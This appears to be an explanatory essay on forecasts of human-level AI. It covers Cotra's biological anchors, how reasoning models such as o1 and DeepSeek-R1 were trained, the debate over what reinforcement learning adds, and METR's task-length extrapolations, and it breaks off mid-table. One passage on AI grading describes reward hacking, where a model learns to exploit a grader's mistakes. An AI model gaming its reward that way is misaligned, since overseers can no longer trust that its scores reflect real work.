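# Timelines to human-level AI: the arguments for short and long forecasts since the reasoning models

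## What timeline forecasts predict, and where they stood before 2025

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some defined level of ability, usually the ability to do the intellectual work that people now do for a living. The AI Futures Project, in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), traces such forecasts back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Also in 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and he has kept to that date.

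Ajeya Cotra, who worked on timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained how these dates affect a funder's plans in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). If powerful AI has a fair chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, a funder can guess which institutions will build it and roughly what techniques they will use. A wait of 40 years or more would favour slower work, such as programmes for high-school students.

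### The milestones

Much of the disagreement over dates is about what is being forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but each forecaster defines it a little differently. OpenAI's definition, which BlueDot Impact quotes in an introduction to the debate, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This test could be easier to meet, because it covers "most" work rather than "nearly all", or harder, because economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as plumbing as well as cognitive ones such as accountancy.

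Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Cotra told Filan that she measures this as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She wanted a term that would avoid arguments about whether a machine can have feelings, or whether one program or many did the work. Many specialised systems could together meet her test without any of them being an AGI.

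The AI Futures Project largely drops the word AGI and defines narrower milestones, three of which matter most here.

- An **Automated Coder (AC)** is AI for which a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's wording of December 2025, the AI, using 5% of the company's computing power, must be as productive alone as the human programmers would be without AI.
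- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. It must already be an Automated Coder, and it must also match the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The test imagines it in today's economy with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare: it must then be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, though not all at once.

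Forecasters who expect the same events can give different dates for "human-level AI" because they define it differently. Two forecasters might both expect an Automated Coder in 2030, a TED-AI in 2034, and tenfold growth only in 2042, because factories, power stations and clinical trials take years however capable the planner. If one uses the term for automated coding and the other for the change in the economy, they will answer 2030 and 2042. Real answers can differ by much more. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

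### How a forecast is stated

A careful forecaster does not name a year but spreads probability over many years. The result is a distribution, and two single dates can stand for it. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. The mode is the single most likely date. Here is an invented forecast in which they differ:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
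|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 9% | 27% |
| 2030 | 7% | 34% |
| 2031 | 6% | 40% |
| 2032 | 5% | 45% |
| 2033 | 5% | 50% |
| 2034 to 2043 | 3% each year | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% in all | |

The mode is 2028 and the median is the end of 2033, so a journalist could truthfully report either date and leave readers with a different impression. The two dates differ because a milestone can arrive only a few years early but may arrive many decades late. For example, in December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast a 10% chance that coding would be automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance by 2085.

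Forecasts can also be conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. One common condition is that time has passed without the milestone being reached. If 2030 ends without the milestone in the table, 66 percentage points of probability remain. Half of them fall before the end of 2039, so the median moves from 2033 to 2039 even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about the technology. A median that moves later as the years pass is therefore weak evidence that anyone's reasoning has failed.

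The other common condition is that nobody intervenes. Cotra's forecast excluded events from outside the field that might halt research. One reader of Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, objected that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast with this condition would look bad in hindsight because it had left out one of the largest factors. That seems right, and it is a reason to check whether each forecast has this condition before comparing their dates.

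### Ways of forecasting

The simplest method is to extrapolate a trend. The forecaster plots some measure of ability against time, decides what level would amount to the milestone, and extends the line to that level. The best-known recent measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and that the chosen level really corresponds to the milestone, and the second assumption is often the weaker one. To judge how long a trend will continue, the AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a trend five or six years old supports a forecast for the next few years but is very little help in forecasting the 2050s.

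A second approach is to estimate how much computation the milestone needs and when somebody will be able to pay for it. This makes sense only if computation is the main constraint and the amount needed can be guessed before the machine is built.

Others extrapolate economic data. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, but they give it some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

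Another method is to ask experts. This assumes that people who know how to build AI have also thought about how fast it will improve, which the AI Futures Project doubts. In the 2023 survey, answers differed greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability, which should not affect a considered opinion.

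Finally, a forecaster can reason about which abilities are missing. People learn on the job from a handful of attempts; if AI cannot, and the job requires it, then the date depends on how long that gap takes to close. This method can account for abilities that no benchmark measures, but the forecaster must judge both that the ability is necessary and that present methods will not supply it. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that new breakthroughs may be needed but points out that this makes AI distant only if researchers could not achieve them within decades, even with so much money and talent entering the field. He also complains that people who say AI lacks "true understanding" have seldom specified it well enough to predict which tasks will prove hard. The complaint is fair, though an ability can be missing even if no one has described it well.

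### Pretraining, computation and scaling

The systems these forecasts concern are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, the network makes a prediction for each example, and a procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions on similar examples. A language model's first stage of training, and traditionally its largest, is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Later stages train the model to be a helpful assistant or, since late 2024, to reason before it answers.

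All of this consumes arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine; FLOP alone measures the size of a job.)

Scaling means making the network larger, giving it more text and spending more computation on it. Researchers found that performance then improves along regular curves, which they call scaling laws. The laws also indicate how much data to add as the network grows. Cotra's forecast drew on a 2020 result that a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data, and so about 60 times the computation. In her update, Cotra noted that the 2022 "Chinchilla" result raised this to ten times the data, and so about 100 times the computation. Scaling appeals to forecasters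 because they can measure computation, while they have no unit for measuring ideas.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft report for Open Philanthropy, was the standard quantitative forecast for several years. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. Cotra thought this gave dates that were too early, because a computer able to run a mind is no use until somebody finds the program. Modern AI researchers find the program by training a model, so she tried to estimate what that training would cost.

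Cotra first estimated how much computation the brain performs. It has some 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to between one and ten FLOP, the brain runs at around 10^15 FLOP per second. Critics argue that the cells may be doing much more than this, and Cotra allowed a wide margin for that possibility. She then multiplied her estimate by ten because human engineering tends to lag behind nature (she compares cameras with eyes), although the machine need not match a person in everything. That gave a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second, with about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

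The cost of training such a model follows from a formula:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in a second. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K P*^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, according to a scaling law. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting a word, *H* might be a second. For running a research project, it might be a year, or about 30 million seconds, and training would then take 30 million times as much computation. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. Its size depends on whether long tasks break down into short ones. Karnofsky observes that an AI that has learned to write a good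 next sentence can perhaps write an essay one sentence at a time, in which case it would not need a million attempts at whole essays.

Cotra did not choose one answer. She took six "anchors", each a different idea of what it would mean to train a brain, and weighted them. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022) sets them out as follows:

| Anchor | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
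|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
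| More than any of these suggests | | 10% |

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the largest economy. Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Other models of the period gave far lower probabilities. One of them, listed in a comparison by Epoch AI and built on "semi-informative priors", gave an 11% chance by 2050.

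The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the forecast's anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, probably before 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked elaborate but rested on one or two guessed numbers. This second criticism has held up very well. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and adjusted its rate downwards, and she wrote at the time that she had studied this part least. As a result, effective computation, the raw amount multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. After ten years at those rates, the totals differ by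 a factor of more than 50,000. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030.

That correction fixes the estimate of how fast the supply of computation has grown, but the estimate of how much a transformative system needs is still a guess based on brains.

By mid-2024 many forecasts had moved earlier than Cotra's original date. Her median had been 2040 since 2022, and the academics surveyed in 2023 had given 2047 for machines better than people at every task. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. Their date at the start of 2025 was July 2031, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. AGI before 2030 was a serious position, but most of these medians were later.

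## Late 2024 to early 2025: how reasoning models shortened forecasts

The scaling laws behind Cotra's forecast describe pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, whose improvements came mainly from sources other than pretraining. It was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model that developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure makes attempts like the better ones more likely.

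OpenAI kept most of its method private, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1*, with enough detail to follow the training step by step.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

Researchers already knew that language models do better on hard problems when a prompt asks them to work step by step, and better still after training on worked solutions. But people had to write those solutions, and a model that imitates them may never find a better approach. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it no worked solutions at all. The resulting model was R1-Zero. Its training repeated four steps:

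1. The developers choose a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with one numerical answer or a coding task with a set of tests.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward for a correct final answer, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
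4. The training procedure compares the 16 attempts with one another. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

Advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and that a correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, leaving aside the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and each incorrect one −0.58. Other results would give these values:

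| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. If every attempt fails, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes gets the answer right.

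Two mechanisms keep the training stable. One limits how far a single batch can change the probability of any token, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual method before this, also needed a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an attempt would earn. Comparing attempts within a group makes that network unnecessary. DeepSeek used 32 problems and 512 attempts in each training step, so its 10,400 steps covered about 5.3 million attempts.

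During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its attempts also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. It began to check earlier steps and change its approach. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work.

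R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, further training on general tasks, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so nearly all the gain in mathematics came from trial and error alone.

### Spending more computation on each answer

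A reasoning model also benefits from more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. This compute can be increased by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or by having it attempt the problem many times and then choosing among the answers.

OpenAI used both with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, or 9% according to the appendix. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts. Its graphs show o1's accuracy rising smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. They plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again.

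Making many attempts helps most when there is a way to recognise a good one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the rules for human contestants. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's grading system picked out the best submissions, and most office work has no equivalent.

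The result that most surprised people outside mathematics came in December 2024, when ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of reasoning, tried a preview of OpenAI's next model, o3. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-1 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and memorised knowledge helps little. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and even o1's scores were modest. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%, but this cost thousands of dollars a puzzle.

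ARC Prize had long argued that language models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had learned, and so could not adapt to a new kind of task. It wrote that o3 had overcome this limit, probably by searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that worked. All intuitions about AI, it said, "will need to get updated for o3". It added that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

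OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much this had raised its score. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computation available for each answer. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at its medium one. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it scored below 3%. The released model's improvement over GPT-4o was still large, but much smaller than that of the preview that had changed people's minds. Later models have far surpassed these early results.

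### Why forecasters moved their dates

During 2024 many observers suspected that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. That would have been a good reason for later forecasts if pretraining had been the only source of progress, but reinforcement learning had become a second source, and it seemed to have plenty of room to grow. Benjamin Todd, a writer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on computation for R1's reinforcement learning, and other companies could afford vastly more.

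The new method also eased worries about the finite supply of human text for pretraining, because a reasoning model can produce its own training material. Developers can have it attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a checker accepts, and train the next model on them. That model should then solve harder problems, and its solutions can be used to train the one after it. The checker adds information that the model did not have, so the process isn't circular.

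Wiblin recounts that people in the industry also hoped practice at mathematics and code would make models competent at messy tasks where success is hard to check, such as organising an event. Developers had earlier trained models to follow instructions, and that training had carried over surprisingly well to nearly everything users asked for.

The first results gave mixed evidence about this. Todd points out that o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without special training for it. But in OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, and did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise reports no great improvement over DeepSeek's earlier model in software engineering, where slow tests had prevented large-scale reinforcement learning. On balance, these results suggested that the gains were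 largest where developers had trained the model directly.

The heads of the AI companies nevertheless became much more confident. In autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI could be "as soon as 10 years" away. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. That same month Sam Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "powerful capabilities" within two to three years. All three had a commercial interest in optimism, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. But Hassabis had the same interest in the autumn, so it doesn't easily explain why his forecast shortened so much in a few months.

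### Todd's four drivers

In March 2025 Todd argued explicitly for this optimism in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated in October 2026. He identified four drivers of recent progress and argued that all of them could continue until about 2028.

The first was pretraining, where Todd estimated that effective computation was growing about twelvefold a year, fourfold from larger training runs and threefold from better algorithms. By 2028 a developer could train a model with about 300,000 times the effective computation of GPT-4. That is the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs.

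Reinforcement learning was the second driver, and Todd expected it to grow fastest early on because it started from a small base. The third was inference compute. He estimated that GPT-4o could make good use of about a minute of reasoning and o1 of about an hour, and he thought developers could extend this much further for the most valuable problems. A customer with an important enough problem could in effect pay for early access to a future model's abilities.

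The last driver was agent scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out long tasks. It gives the model a memory and tools such as a web browser, and feeds back the result of each action so that the model can revise its plan. In long tasks, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If a hotel booking takes 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the booking in about 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%.

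Todd concluded that by 2028 AI might reason better than people, have expert knowledge of every field and complete projects lasting several weeks. He based the last of these on extrapolating the trend in the length of tasks that models could do. He also expected money, chips and other inputs to become much harder to expand around 2030, so AI would either reach roughly human level by then or improve much more slowly afterwards.

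This argument is more convincing about the inputs than about what they will produce. Companies were already building the data centres for larger training runs, so it was reasonable to expect several more years of growth in computation. But that growth may not produce every ability a job requires. Todd accepted this and gave what he considered the best case against his view. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable check, but much professional work consists of long, vague tasks that depend on knowing the people and history involved. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output less than doubles.

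He replied that long tasks may break down into short ones, as Karnofsky had suggested when discussing Cotra's horizon length, and that an AI could grade the attempts when no program can, since judging a business plan is easier than writing one. But a model trained on another model's grades can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek had already found that this got worse with more training, so it used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. AI grading may well work better with stronger graders, but the early experience gave no reason to expect it to be as dependable as checking a sum.

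By October 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that pretraining was still producing gains, although its growth had slowed somewhat as companies found better uses for their computation. Reinforcement learning had gone from a tiny fraction of training computation to a majority of it, so from then on it could grow only about as fast as the total. Todd said it worked "at least a bit" for tasks that are hard to check. Wiblin had been more negative in January 2026. He thought models had become much better at mathematics and code during 2025, but that the gains had not spread to other work as broadly as people had hoped.

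### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A more basic objection to the second driver came a month after Todd's article. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning had only made models more likely to produce solutions that the base model, the model before this training, could already find, and had not taught them to solve anything new.

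The group measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a base model might be able to solve 80, but with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it might be able to solve only 70, but with a 60% chance on each attempt. The trained model would then solve about 42 problems with one attempt at each, compared with about 8 for the base model. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 80 and the trained model about 70.

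Yue and colleagues compared several open models of between 7 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

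The base models might have reached correct answers by guessing, so the researchers read through a base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program must pass every test. The researchers also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two AIME problems.

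This finding fits how the training works. When every attempt fails, the advantage is zero, so training has to begin with solutions that the base model sometimes finds. DeepSeek similarly says that its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, which let it generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out. If that is all reinforcement learning can do, Todd's second driver depends on his first. The gains from reinforcement learning would run out once the model reliably used everything it had learned in pretraining, and a slowdown in pretraining would eventually slow both drivers.

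The mechanism does leave a way past this limit, because each update changes the model, and the changed model may find a solution that the original would almost never have found. *RL Grokking Recipe* (September 2025) tested this on families of artificial problems that called for strategies outside the model's earlier experience. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model reached a 100% pass rate on one family. The paper also cites an earlier project, ProRL, in which longer training expanded what a model could solve on letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly. These results count against the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base. They are weaker evidence of how often it does so, since the researchers chose the puzzles and the training schedule to make such a discovery possible.

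*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found support for both positions in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In a separate test, however, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped. The paper interprets this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. The result shows that the improvement went beyond the format of the answers, but accuracy would also rise if the model were only finding its old solutions more reliably.

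Yue and colleagues did find one method that expanded the range of problems a model could solve. This was distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Frontier models have no stronger teacher, but Todd's article describes a way to make one. Developers let a model reason for much longer than usual, then train its successor to reach the same answers quickly. If that works, inference compute could supply new abilities that reinforcement learning does not. Yue and colleagues did not test this, and they also left open whether models trained with much more reinforcement learning would overtake the base model.

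Reliability also matters for forecasting, because 128 attempts are of little use to an employer who cannot tell which one is right. Greater reliability on short steps can also give a model a new ability on long tasks. In the hotel example, a model that got each step right half the time would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. Training that raised the success rate per step to 99% would add nothing by Yue and colleagues' standard, because the base model could already do every step, yet only the trained model could book the hotel.

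Later results in mathematics suggest that any ceiling was much higher than the early experiments implied. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult benchmark from Epoch AI, while o1 had solved hardly any. By September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark's hardest tier, and Epoch AI listed six of its 50 unsolved research problems as solved by AI. Those six solutions could not have been in any pretraining text. Larger base models and more inference compute also contributed, so these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, in mathematics that was enough to reach results no person had found.

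## March 2025: extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

No score on a benchmark such as FrontierMath clearly shows that a model can do a mathematician's job, and a benchmark cannot measure further progress once models have saturated it. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, proposed a measure that reduces both problems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They called this length the model's 50% time horizon and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

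METR chose to measure task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). METR's time horizon concerns what a finished model can do, unlike Cotra's similarly named "effective horizon length", which concerns how much experience a model needs during training.

### How METR measures a time horizon

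The first suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps taking between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script; 97 software tasks taking between one minute and 30 hours; and seven machine-learning research projects taking eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Every task was self-contained, and a program could score the result.

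METR first had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on the attempts in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without such times, researchers estimated the length.

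Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fitted a curve to each model's results:

Chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For an 80% chance, the expression inside σ must equal log 4, which gives:

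80% horizon = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Then *β* is about 0.86, and the curve predicts these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
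| 8 hours | 14% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 1% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks, and a model's chance on any particular task may be very different. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its current estimates, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

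Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts to see why horizons had grown. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The comparison is imperfect because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but it fits what DeepSeek saw during reinforcement learning, when its model began to check its work and change its approach.

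### From minutes to days

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from the announcement of that suite (METR, 2026). METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, so its current values for those five models differ somewhat from those shown. The last two rows date from after the correction.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Before or after correction |
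|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
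| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 (added to METR's page) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | after |

The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), who read it from METR's page in April. The interval for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report on the evaluation.

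METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, with results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The group had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These are second-hand reports of METR's measurements, and "about a working week" loosely describes an estimate that may have a very wide uncertainty interval.

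The doubling time depends on where the trend begins. In January, METR estimated it at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for models since 2024. METR gave no interval for the last estimate.

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so replacing and repairing tasks made progress look about 20% faster. The new suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between published doubling times.

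### When the trend reaches a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The calculation is simple enough to repeat with the later estimates:

Days needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ starting horizon)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in late February 2025. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167), or 7.38, doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that would take 657 days, until December 2026. At 80% reliability, the horizon starts at about 12 minutes, so reaching 167 hours takes 9.71 doublings.

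| Doubling time | Models used for the trend | Growth in a year | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 17-fold | December 2026 | July 2027 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 7-fold | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | 3.6-fold | February 2029 | May 2030 |

Forecasts based on the same model, target and published data give dates more than two years apart, depending only on which earlier models the forecaster includes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another 7 to 15 months.

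Models that came out after METR estimated these trends provide a test of them. Here are the dates at which each line, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reaches the horizons that METR later found:

| Horizon | Model that reached it | 89-day line | 131-day line | 196-day line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | January 2026 | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, by May 2026 | February 2026 | August 2026 | April 2027 |
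| 40 hours | GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 | June 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

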